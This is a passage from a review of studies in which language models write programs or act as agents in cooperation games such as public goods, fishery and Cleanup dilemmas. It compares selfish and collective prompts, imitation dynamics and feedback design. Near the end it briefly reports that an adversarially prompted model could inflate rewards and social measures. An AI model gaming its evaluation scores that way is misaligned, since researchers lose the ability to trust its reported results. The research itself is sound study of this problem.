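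The fingerprints show that the attitude in the prompt generally carries over into the code, with collective programs cooperating more than selfish ones almost everywhere. The main exception is the stock game, where Claude's selfish programs cooperate more than its collective ones in later rounds. Willis and colleagues think this is because the selfish programs have run the stock down by then and have to let it recover.

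Nearly all the selfish programs defect in the last round. Among the collective programs, only Gemini's do this to any great extent, in the public goods and stock games. Defecting in the last round is sensible in the stock game, for the reason given above, but it lowers the group's total payoff in the public goods game.

Gemini's collective and selfish programs also differ less in how much they cooperate than the other models' do. Of the three models, Gemini writes the least cooperative collective programs and the most cooperative selfish ones. First-round cooperation matters a great deal, and Gemini's selfish programs are much more likely than the other models' selfish programs to cooperate in that round.

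The exact word in the prompt also matters. Willis and colleagues measure how far the programs written for one word are from other sets of programs, relative to the spread within the sets. In the public goods game, Claude's programs for "altruistic" are 0.63 from its other collective programs and 3.09 from its selfish ones, so the word has the intended effect. Its programs for "collective" are less distinct from the selfish ones, with distances of 0.82 and 1.66. In the stock game, all three models' programs for "collective" are closer to the selfish programs than to the programs for the other three collective words. A user who asks for a "collective" strategy in that game may get something quite different from one who asks for an "altruistic" strategy.

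### Groups with more and more selfish programs

Next, Willis and colleagues formed groups by drawing a single model's programs at random, and varied how many were selfish.

Gemini's groups did best as the share of selfish programs grew, especially in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues trace this to the first round. Most programs base their next move on how many opponents cooperated in the previous round, so a selfish program can set off mutual cooperation by contributing at the start or prevent it by defecting. Small groups of Gemini's programs do well in the stock game even when all of them are selfish. In the threshold game, no model's programs averted the disaster in groups of 64 with a selfish majority.

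An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, tested six models, most of them older: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The attitudes in that version were "collective" and "exploitative". In the public goods game, DeepSeek R1's groups did well even when every program was exploitative, while Claude's exploitative groups got the lowest possible score. In the stock game, results worsened for every model as groups grew. Only Claude's programs reached the best possible total at every group size, and only when all of them were collective.

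### Why collective programs contribute too much

In the February version's threshold game, Claude's and Gemini's groups did best when about half of the programs were collective, and did worse when more were. Collective programs tend to contribute, and once half of the group is contributing, each extra contribution lowers the contributor's payoff without benefiting the group.

The players need to split into contributors and non-contributors, but every program is written for the same position in a symmetric game. Narrow Tunnel poses the same problem for two players, who have to settle who goes first, but here there may be 64 players. Once exactly half contribute, nobody gains by deviating, since a contributor who stops causes the disaster and drops from 2 points to 1. But the rules don't favour any of the many ways to choose that half.

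Some of GPT-5 Mini's programs tried to solve this with a rota, such as having players with even numbers contribute in even rounds. The prompt had ruled out prearranged schedules, and the other programs did not follow the rotas. The rota programs then treated the missed turns as defections and punished them by no longer contributing. GPT-5 Mini's results were very poor in groups of 16 or more.

Contributing too much is a safer mistake than contributing too little. In a group of four, two unnecessary contributions reduce the total from 10 to 8, while one missing contribution reduces it from 10 to 3. Contributing is therefore a sensible choice for a program that is meant to benefit the group but can't predict what the others will do, much as removing the wall is for a player in Cat & Dog.

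The all-or-nothing choice makes this problem worse. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows partial payments. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund falls short of 120 units, all players risk losing whatever they have kept. They can reach the target with an equal split if each pays 2 every round, and text agents found this split easily. When six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite played together, 99.7% of the players paid exactly 2 in every round. Claude Haiku 4.5's players paid an average of about 21 units, close to the fair share of 20.

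An exact split leaves no margin for error. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last. When one copy of it joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the group reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini copies always reached it. Groups of models that contributed more than their share could make up the shortfall.

### What happens when users copy whoever earns more

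As in their two-player study, Willis and colleagues simulate a population in which people copy whatever earns more, but users now choose a model as well as an attitude. In each generation, the users' programs play four games in randomly formed groups. A user i who compares results with another user j then copies j's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

Here π_i and π_j are the two users' payoffs, and β is the strength of selection. If both earned the same, the probability is 50%. With β = 1, it rises to 73% if j earned one point more and falls to 27% if j earned one point less. A higher β makes users more sensitive to the difference.

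This table shows welfare efficiency after imitation, for the main experiment and several variations:

| Version | Public goods, 4 | Threshold, 4 | Stock, 4 | Public goods, 64 | Threshold, 64 | Stock, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (β = 1, 4 games) | 65% | 57% | 91% | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| 16 games per generation | 63% | 57% | 90% | 4% | 23% | 14% |
| Weaker selection (β = 0.25) | 71% | 67% | 83% | 19% | 26% | 24% |
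| Stronger selection (β = 4) | 49% | 56% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 8% |
| February version | 20% | 52% | 73% | 12% | 20% | 5% |

In the public goods game, 4% means that only two or three players in a group of 64 contribute. In the threshold game, the programs selected by imitation scored 23%, which is no better than a group in which nobody contributes. The score measures where a group's total falls between the worst and best possible totals. For 64 players, the worst total is 33 points, which occurs when 31 players contribute and the group falls one short of the threshold, and the best is 160. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, so the group scores (64 − 33) / (160 − 33), or 24%.

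Even the 57% scored by groups of four in the threshold game is modest, since four programs that always contributed, regardless of what the others did, would score 71%.

Selfish programs became more common in large groups, but attitude alone doesn't explain the scores. In the stock game with 16 games per generation, collective users made up 54% of the population when groups had four members and 20% when they had 64. With stronger selection, their share in groups of four fell to 12%, but efficiency rose to 94%. Selfish users of Gemini then made up 87% of the population, and their programs maintain the stock well in small groups. In groups of 64, the winners in the public goods and threshold games were mostly selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini, whose programs defect more often.

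### Why small groups protect cooperation

The payoffs are one reason. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of four, but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. In the stock game, a single heavy user in a group of four reduces the next round's stock by 16%, from 16 to 13.5. In a group of 64, the stock falls only from 256 to about 254, which hardly affects the heavy user.

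In the February version, Willis and colleagues also pointed to luck in how groups form. If half of all users are collective, about one in 16 groups of four will contain only collective programs. Such a group earns a lot, and others copy its members. A group of 64 will practically never be all collective. But playing 16 games instead of 4, which evens out much of this luck, made almost no difference to the results, so lucky groupings are probably not the main explanation.

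The programs' reactions to each other may matter more, as two of the typical programs that Willis and colleagues print for the public goods game illustrate. Gemini's collective program contributes at first and continues while enough opponents do (at least two in a group of four). Otherwise it stops, then contributes again with a probability of 50% in each round. GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish program defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes only if at least half of its opponents contributed in each of the previous two rounds and the number contributing isn't falling. If fewer than half contribute for two rounds in a row, it never contributes again.

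Suppose a user is about to join three others and has to choose between these two programs. Working through the code gives these average payoffs per round:

| The other three programs | User picks the collective program | User picks the selfish program |
|---|---|---|
| 3 collective | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 2 collective, 1 selfish | 1.93 | 1.34 |
| 1 collective, 2 selfish | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 3 selfish | 0.83 | 1.00 |

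The selfish program earns more in every row except the one where the group already has two collective programs and one selfish program. If the user adds a third collective program to that group, each collective program has enough contributing partners to continue. The selfish program joins them from the third round, and all four contribute until the last round. If the user adds a second selfish program instead, each collective program has only one other contributor and stops, and the selfish programs never start.

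If half of all users have each program, this decisive case comes up 37.5% of the time, and the collective program scores about 0.13 points more per round on average. In a group of 64, one program is decisive only if exactly 32 of the other 63 are collective, which happens about 10% of the time. The selfish program then scores about 0.17 points more on average. With the same two programs, cooperation therefore scores higher in small groups and free-riding scores higher in large ones. The real populations contain many more kinds of program, so the size of the effect will differ, but most typical programs react to the number of contributors in a similar way.

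The threshold game works the same way even without such reactions. A player who contributes gives up 1 point and gets back 2 if that contribution averts the disaster. In a group of 64 where the other players each contribute half of the time, the chance of this is about 10%, so the player gets back about 0.2 points on average.

A larger population can help cooperation, although larger groups reduced it in Willis and colleagues' experiments. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and simulated imitation in populations of 6 and 30, using results from five models. With six players, the whole population is one group. Players who contribute less than the rest of their group always end up with more, so the model that contributed least spread and groups reached the target less often. At high risk, the success rate was 47%, compared with 76% if users had picked models at random. With 30 players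 in randomly mixed groups, members of successful groups could end up with more than members of unsuccessful ones, and imitation favoured the fair-sharing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

### How much the result depends on the assumptions

The harm done by large groups is the most reliable finding. It appears in all three games, at every selection strength, and in the February version, which used different models and a different imitation rule. Under that rule, the 64 most successful of 512 users kept their choices, and the rest copied others in proportion to payoff, with a 10% chance of a random change.

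It is less certain that small groups offer protection. In the February version, groups of four reached only 20% efficiency in the public goods game, compared with 65% in the later version. Exploitative users of Claude Haiku 4.5 dominated most of the February simulations, but selfish users of GPT-5.4 Mini did best in most large groups in the later version. Claude Haiku 4.5 took part both times, so a model's success evidently depends on which other models are available to copy.

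All three models in the later version are small. Chirra and colleagues found that stronger models write better programs for whichever goal the prompt sets, but the effect here is hard to predict. A better selfish program might exploit others more efficiently, or it might contribute more often when doing so raises its own payoff, as Gemini's seem to. The February results suggest the first, since newer models tended to produce worse outcomes than older ones when prompted for exploitative strategies. Letting models revise their programs could also change the results. Each program is the model's first working translation of its own description, and a few test games would reveal when all the programs in a group are waiting for another to start.

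Imitation in the simulations depends only on payoffs, but Willis and colleagues note that real users also have brand loyalties and costs of switching. Weaker selection, which roughly approximates this inertia, raised efficiency in the 64-player public goods game from 4% to 19%, so users who are slow to switch would make the collapse less severe but would not prevent it.

Large groups probably fail mainly because the players are anonymous and can't communicate. If a program can't tell who defected, it can't punish the defector without punishing everybody, and it has no reputation of its own to protect. People who share fisheries, pastures or irrigation systems often make rules, watch each other and penalise cheats. Programs could do the same if the game allowed it, and Willis and colleagues suggest studying which of these mechanisms would work.

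### Text agents sharing a fishery

Text agents are a useful comparison because they can talk. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The catches then become public, the agents discuss them, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit of 100 tons. Fishing ends if the stock falls below 5 tons. The five agents can each take 10 tons from a full lake every month indefinitely. Their total catch is then half of the stock, the same fraction that restrained players take in Willis and colleagues' game. GovSim's two other scenarios have the same mathematics but involve sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

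Most models of the time destroyed the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, keeping it going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with 46.7%. For the four models with the highest survival rates, removing the discussions increased overuse by 22%. When a newcomer instructed to act purely selfishly joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

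Piatti and colleagues found that poor foresight was a large part of the problem. They added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone caught more than a given amount. With this sentence, the resource lasted four months longer on average. A generated program can calculate that limit in a line of code and apply it in every round, so the harder task in the stock game with programs is getting others to respect it.

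Newer text agents still vary widely. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, ran a similar fishery for 12 rounds in which each agent needs at least 7 tons per round to stay in the game. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents all survived in each of five runs. Each caught exactly 7 tons, for a total of 70% of what the lake could sustain. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents overfished in every round and lasted 2.6 rounds on average. Both models also wrote programs for Willis and colleagues, where GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish programs were among the most damaging in large groups. The comparison is loose, because Rehm's agents could talk and weren't told to be selfish, but it shows that a model's results in one setting do little to predict its results in the other.

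Taking away communication makes the fishery much harder. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran all three GovSim scenarios without discussions, using the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With an ordinary prompt, the resource lasted for 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. Asking each agent to predict the others' next moves raised this only to 32.2%, since an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take its own share first. A prompt based on Hayler and colleagues' coordination-friendly definition reached 59.2%. Yuan and colleagues' own method reached 85.2% by asking each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and then to take only its own part.

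Rehm's agents could also make binding rules, which Willis and colleagues' programs could not. An agent could propose a law, such as a limit on everyone's catch, by writing it as a Python function. A script tested the proposal, the agents voted on it, and an approved law ran automatically in every later round. Claude Haiku 4.5's agents survived in none of five runs without this power and in four of five with it. Across eight models, the share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%. With 40 runs in each condition, this difference could still be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons Rehm made.

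The laws helped much less when fish were scarce. In a version where the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, no agent starved in 2.5% of runs with laws and 0% of runs without them. The agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest, but they almost always voted the proposal down when the ballot named that member.

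## Gathering and Cleanup: sharing resources on a map

In the earlier group games, players chose between two options each round. In Gathering and Cleanup, players walk around a grid, so sharing well also requires them to find routes, time their actions and decide who works where. Gallego tested both games with ten copies of one generated program.

### Apples, beams and a dirty river

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Gathering as a two-player game. Players earn 1 point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a fixed time. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself. Two neural networks learned the game separately, each from its own reward. They fired more often when apples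 grew back slowly or when rivals stayed out longer.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduced Cleanup, a game set on a map with an orchard and a river that slowly fills with waste. Fewer apples grow as the river gets dirtier, and above a certain level of waste none do. Each player earns most by staying in the orchard while others clean, but the apples stop growing if nobody cleans. Five networks that each learned from their own reward did not solve this problem. When Hughes and colleagues also deducted points from networks for earning more than the others, a crude form of guilt, groups of five settled on having two players do most of the cleaning.

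Gallego uses larger versions of both games, with ten players and 1,000 steps. The Gathering map has about 120 places where apples grow, and both apples and players who have been hit return after 25 steps. In Cleanup, a player loses 1 point for each use of the cleaning beam, which took only time in the original. Players also have a penalty beam. The player who fires it loses 1 point, and the target loses 50 points and is removed for 25 steps.

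### Four ways to score a group

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) argue that no single number can describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests. They propose four measures, which Gallego adopts. Let N be the number of players, H the number of steps and Rᵢ the total reward of player i.

Efficiency: U = (1/H) Σᵢ Rᵢ

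Equality: E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Sustainability: S = (1/N) Σᵢ t̄ᵢ

Peace: P = (1/H) Σₜ aₜ

Here t̄ᵢ is the average step at which player i collects a positive reward, and aₜ is the number of players still in the game at step t.

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step, unlike Willis and colleagues' measure, which is a percentage. Sustainability is about 500 if players collect apples at an even rate for 1,000 steps, and lower if the apples run out early. Peace is 10 if no player ever drops out.

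Equality is harder to interpret because it can be negative when a player has negative earnings. If two players earn 10 and 0, the differences add up to 20, because the formula counts each pair twice. The denominator is 2 × 2 × 10 = 40, so equality is 1 − 20/40 = 0.5. If they earn 10 and −6, the differences add up to 32 and the denominator is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, so equality is 1 − 32/16 = −1.

Equality can therefore go negative when some players lose points, as cleaners often do in Cleanup, and it becomes extreme when gains and losses nearly cancel out. Rewards of 10 and −9 give an equality of −8.5, although they are barely less equal than 10 and −6. A few such games can dominate an average, so average equality in Cleanup is only a rough guide. Players who all lose the same amount get a perfect 1, so a high score can also mislead.

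The measures can also move in opposite directions. In Perolat and colleagues' own game, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so harvesting too fast destroys the supply. Their networks first learned to do exactly that, and collected less than half as much as they had when moving at random. Later they learned to knock each other out, which left fewer players harvesting at any one time. Efficiency and sustainability recovered, but peace declined.

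### Ten copies and three revisions

Gallego asks Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for a program that maximises the reward per player, and tells the model that all ten players will run the same code. Each copy of the program receives the whole map and its own player number. Before each of the three revisions, the model receives the current code and the average reward of every version so far. In one of the two conditions, it also receives the four social measures with a short definition of each.

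Efficiency, one of the four measures, adds nothing to the average reward, because with ten players and 1,000 steps it equals the average reward divided by 100. Any benefit has to come from the other three measures or from the definitions.

There are three comparisons without a generated program, or with a different way of improving one:

- A hand-written program walks to the nearest apple and never cleans or fires.
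- A Q-learner, a simple learning method that stores an estimated value for each action in a table, trains for 1,000 games.
- GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, rewrites the instructions to Gemini instead of revising the program. It sees only the reward.

The table shows average efficiency. For the language models, the range over the runs is in brackets.

| Player | Gathering | Cleanup |
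|---|---|---|
| Claude, no revision | 1.85 (1.52 to 2.02) | −1.01 (−7.90 to 0.93) |
| Claude, reward only | 3.47 (3.39 to 3.56) | 1.14 (1.04 to 1.32) |
| Claude, reward and social measures | 3.53 (1.60 to 4.58) | 1.37 (1.16 to 1.73) |
| Gemini, no revision | 3.71 (1.90 to 4.46) | 0.45 (−2.32 to 1.28) |
| Gemini, reward only | 4.58 (4.48 to 4.63) | 1.79 (1.16 to 2.57) |
| Gemini, reward and social measures | 4.59 (4.50 to 4.65) | 2.75 (1.44 to 3.49) |
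| GEPA with Gemini | 3.45 (3.16 to 3.95) | 0.77 (0.58 to 1.07) |
| Hand-written program | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Q-learner | 0.77 (0.73 to 0.81) | −0.16 (−0.28 to −0.06) |

Revision helps, especially in Cleanup, where Claude's first programs lost points on average. The revised programs also beat all three comparisons in both games, except that Claude's scored about the same as GEPA with Gemini in Gathering. With the hand-written program, nobody cleaned in Cleanup. Its sustainability is 16, meaning the players ate the first apples and then found almost nothing for the rest of the game.

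The social measures had their largest effect in Cleanup. Gemini's efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude's efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37 and its equality from −0.47 to 0.09. In Gathering, neither model's average efficiency changed much.

This evidence is thin, since each condition has only three runs, with five games to score each program, and Gemini's two ranges in Cleanup overlap a good deal. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) weakens the evidence further. It used the procedure with social measures again as a starting point, and Gemini averaged 1.93 in Cleanup and Claude 0.86. Gemini's score is much closer to its earlier score with reward only than to its earlier 2.75 with social measures, and Claude's is below its earlier score with reward only. The measures may still help, but the 54% gain for Gemini is probably an overestimate.

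### Why more feedback might help in one game and not the other

Gallego attributes the difference between the games to what he calls feedback aliasing, in which two opposite mistakes can produce the same reward. In Cleanup, the group's reward rises with the number of cleaners up to a point and then falls, because each use of the beam subtracts a point and cleaners aren't picking apples.

Suppose two programs for Cleanup both earn an average of 60 points per player. Under the first, hardly anyone cleans, and the apples disappear early in the game. Under the second, seven players clean constantly while the other three collect plenty of apples. The average alone isn't enough to determine whether a program needs more cleaners or fewer. The social measures distinguish the two, because the first program scores low on sustainability and the second scores low on equality. According to Gallego, Gathering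 has no such pair of opposite mistakes, so the reward is enough to guide the revisions.

The explanation makes sense, but there is a simpler one for Gemini's results in Gathering. With about 120 apples that each take 25 steps to grow back, the group can collect at most about 120 / 25 = 4.8 apples per step. Gemini's programs already reached 4.58 with only reward as feedback, so better feedback could barely improve them. Claude's programs had more room to improve. Their best result rose from 3.56 to 4.58 with the social measures, but their worst fell from 3.39 to 1.60, and three runs are too few to tell what effect the measures had.

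A model given only the reward can also find out by trial and error whether to use more or fewer cleaners, since it is given the scores of earlier versions. It could add a cleaner and check whether the reward goes up. Three revisions allow few such trials, so the advantage of the social measures might shrink with more revisions. Gallego leaves tests with only some of the measures for future work. Another useful test would be to give the model the amount of waste in the river, which would show whether there is too little or too much cleaning more directly than equality and sustainability do.

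### How the programs divide the map and the work

One Gathering program, written with the social measures, divides the map into territories. It searches outwards from all the players at once and gives each square to the player who can reach it first, taking walls into account. If two players are equally close, the one with the lower number gets it. The territories change as players move. Players never fire, and each goes to the nearest apple in its own territory. If there are no apples there, it waits where one will grow back, and as a last resort it takes any apple it can reach.

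A program written with reward only splits the map into ten vertical strips instead, each 3.8 squares wide. It also has elaborate rules for fighting, such as chasing a rival who has already been hit once. With ten copies of the same program, the group gains nothing from these fights. Gallego suggests that the social measures steer models away from such combat. That can't be true of every run, though, because Gemini's reward-only programs came too close to the ceiling to have wasted much time fighting.

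In Cleanup, the programs differ mainly in how many players clean. One reward-only program allows only four of the ten to clean at all, and each starts at a different level of pollution:

| Player number | Starts cleaning when waste exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 6 | 45% |

The other six never clean, however dirty the river gets. A program written with the social measures adds cleaners as pollution rises. It also checks nearby squares and all four directions to find where the beam will remove the most waste, while the reward-only program cleans from wherever the player is standing.

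Only the first of these improvements fits the explanation about opposite mistakes. Better aim helps whether there are too many cleaners or too few, and none of the social measures directly indicates it. Gallego did not measure how much each feature contributed, for instance by giving the reward-only program the better aim.

### Letting another model redesign the procedure

Gallego had chosen the prompt, the feedback, the helper functions and the number of revisions. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 made these choices instead, working as a research agent that could edit files and run tests. It could read the games' code but not change it. After each edit, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote and revised a program from start to finish. If the resulting program beat the best score so far, the agent kept the edit. Otherwise, it went back to the previous best version.

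The agent's goal was to maximize either efficiency or the reward of the worst-off player, min Rᵢ. The second goal follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just arrangement does as much as possible for those who have least. Gallego ran the search eight times on Cleanup, twice for each combination of model and goal, and four times on Gathering, where efficiency was the only goal. Gathering had four players this time, so its efficiency scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

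| Game and model | Goal of the search | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, Gemini | None (original procedure) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | Worst-off player | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Cleanup, Claude | None (original procedure) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Cleanup, Claude | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
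| Cleanup, Claude | Worst-off player | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |
| Gathering, Gemini | None (original procedure) | 2.04 | 0.90 | 412 |
| Gathering, Gemini | Efficiency | 2.49 | 0.98 | 582 |
| Gathering, Claude | None (original procedure) | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Gathering, Claude | Efficiency | 2.52 | 0.96 | 576 |

The search raised efficiency in every case and nearly closed the gap between Gemini and Claude when efficiency was the goal. GEPA, which can change only the prompt, reached 1.34 with Gemini and 1.04 with Claude in Cleanup on a similar budget.

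In Cleanup, Gemini's programs became much fairer with almost no loss of efficiency. When the search optimized for efficiency, the average player earned about 320 points but the worst-off player lost 211. When it optimized for the worst-off player's score, that player earned 290 and the average fell only to 316. Efficiency fell more with Claude's programs, which Gallego thinks is because Claude had more trouble implementing complicated plans. Gathering needed no separate fairness goal, since all players face the same situation and an efficient division of the map is already close to equal.

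The programs show where the difference in Cleanup comes from. Gemini's best program for efficiency always gives the cleaning to the players with the lowest numbers. Two clean when the river is nearly clear, and more join as waste builds up, until all ten clean once it exceeds 35%. Players 0 and 1 are therefore on duty for the entire game. The best program for the worst-off player rotates the work instead:

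role = (player number + ⌊step / 50⌋) mod 10

Players with roles 1, 4 and 8 clean, and the others collect apples. Everyone's role moves up by one every 50 steps, so over 1,000 steps each player spends 300 on cleaning duty.

This rotation came mostly from the research agent, Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote nearly the same formula into the prompt before Gemini used it. The agent's instructions mentioned assigning roles but not rotating them, and they were the same for both goals except for the choice of score. Yet the agent added a way of sharing the cleaning fairly in all four runs that aimed to help the worst-off player, and in none of the four that aimed for efficiency. In one of the fair designs, all players clean together when waste exceeds 22% and return to the apples once it falls below 8%, with no rotation.

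The agent also changed the feedback. In one run, a negative score for the worst-off player triggered a warning that the cleaning was unfairly shared, with advice to rotate it. In a run that aimed for efficiency, the feedback included an instruction to make at most one small change once efficiency reached 2.5, because further revision kept making good programs worse. Of the 46 edits the agent discarded, Gallego blames 11 on revising a working program too much, eight on overly detailed strategic advice and four on too much feedback. These results qualify the first study's conclusion that richer feedback helps. Feedback helps when the model can act on it, but a long list of diagnostics can make the next program worse.

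The scores are probably a little too high because, in Gallego's description of the search, the same test games are used to choose which edits to keep and to produce the final result, which favors lucky scores. One unchanged setup gave the worst-off player 295 points on one set of games and 100 on another. The agent then increased the number of test games from five to 12. But luck can't explain most of the improvement, because the average over all the programs written during the search also rose, reaching an efficiency of about 2.5 to 3.0 in Cleanup.

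Gallego also tried Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open-weight model. Under the original procedure, its players in Cleanup only fired the cleaning beam and lost 1,000 points each, which counts as perfect equality. A search for efficiency raised efficiency to 0.87, while a search to help the worst-off player raised it to 1.71. Gallego suggests that aiming for fairness led the research agent to clear, structured plans that a weak model could carry out. This explanation is only a possibility, because each goal was tested in a single run.

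Gallego also found that a model with an adversarial prompt could inflate both the rewards and the social measures, so these scores need independent checks.

### What a shared program leaves out

In Leibo's and Hughes's experiments, each network learned to raise its own reward, but in Gallego's, one author writes the code for every player, so asking for the highest reward per player is the same as asking for the highest total. In the follow-up, Gallego acknowledges that this replaces the dilemma with a problem of joint planning, and that self-interested players would not necessarily keep up the resulting cooperation. Hughes and colleagues made a similar point in 2018, when they declined to train their networks on the group's total reward because this assumes away the question of why an individual would be altruistic.

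Under Gemini's efficient programs, the worst-off player loses about 200 points. If that player belonged to a separate user, the user could replace the program with one that stands still and earns 0. Rotation makes cooperation more attractive, since even the worst-off player earns 290, but a player could still be tempted to skip its 300 steps of cleaning duty. It would avoid losing points for cleaning and have more time to collect apples, while the extra waste would affect everyone. Whether skipping would raise its score depends on how much the missing cleaner slows the growth of apples, which Gallego did not test.

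Sharing a program also solves the coordination problem that made many programs fail in other games. GPT-5 Mini's rotas failed in the threshold game because the other players had no information about them. The same idea works in Cleanup because all ten players use their player numbers to follow the same rota. Seeing the whole map also helps because every copy can calculate the same territories.

Other designs keep the players' decisions separate. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) describes a simplified Cleanup without a map, in which four text agents each decide every round whether to harvest or clean, and can send the group a short message first. An agent that cleans gets nothing that round, so agents are still tempted to leave the work to others. With generated programs, one could use a loop like that of Hennes and colleagues, in which a model writes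 the best response to the other players' programs. Starting from ten copies of the rotating program, the model would rewrite one player's code to maximise that player's reward alone. If the new program still cleaned, the rotation would have held up against self-interested play.

A milder test would mix programs that different models wrote for the same purpose. Like Gemini's program, one of Claude's rotates the cleaning every 50 steps, but it assigns two cleaners at a time instead of three. If players 0 to 4 ran Gemini's program and players 5 to 9 ran Claude's, between one and four players would be cleaning at a time, or 2.5 on average. That might be enough to keep the apples growing. Programs with permanent roles could do much worse, because each might assign the cleaning to player numbers that the other program controls. Gallego lists groups with different programs as future work.
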